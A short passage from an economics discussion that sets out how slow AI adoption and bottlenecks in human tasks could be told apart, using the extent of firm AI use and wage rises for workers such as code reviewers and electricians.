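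Slow diffusion and bottleneck tasks could both produce modest growth in output, so telling them apart requires knowing how much firms use AI. If agents did most of the coding, analysis and drafting across the economy and output still rose only a little, slow adoption could no longer be the main obstacle. If human tasks are the bottleneck, pay should also rise for the people who do them, such as code reviewers or electricians, while slow adoption alone gives no reason to expect that.
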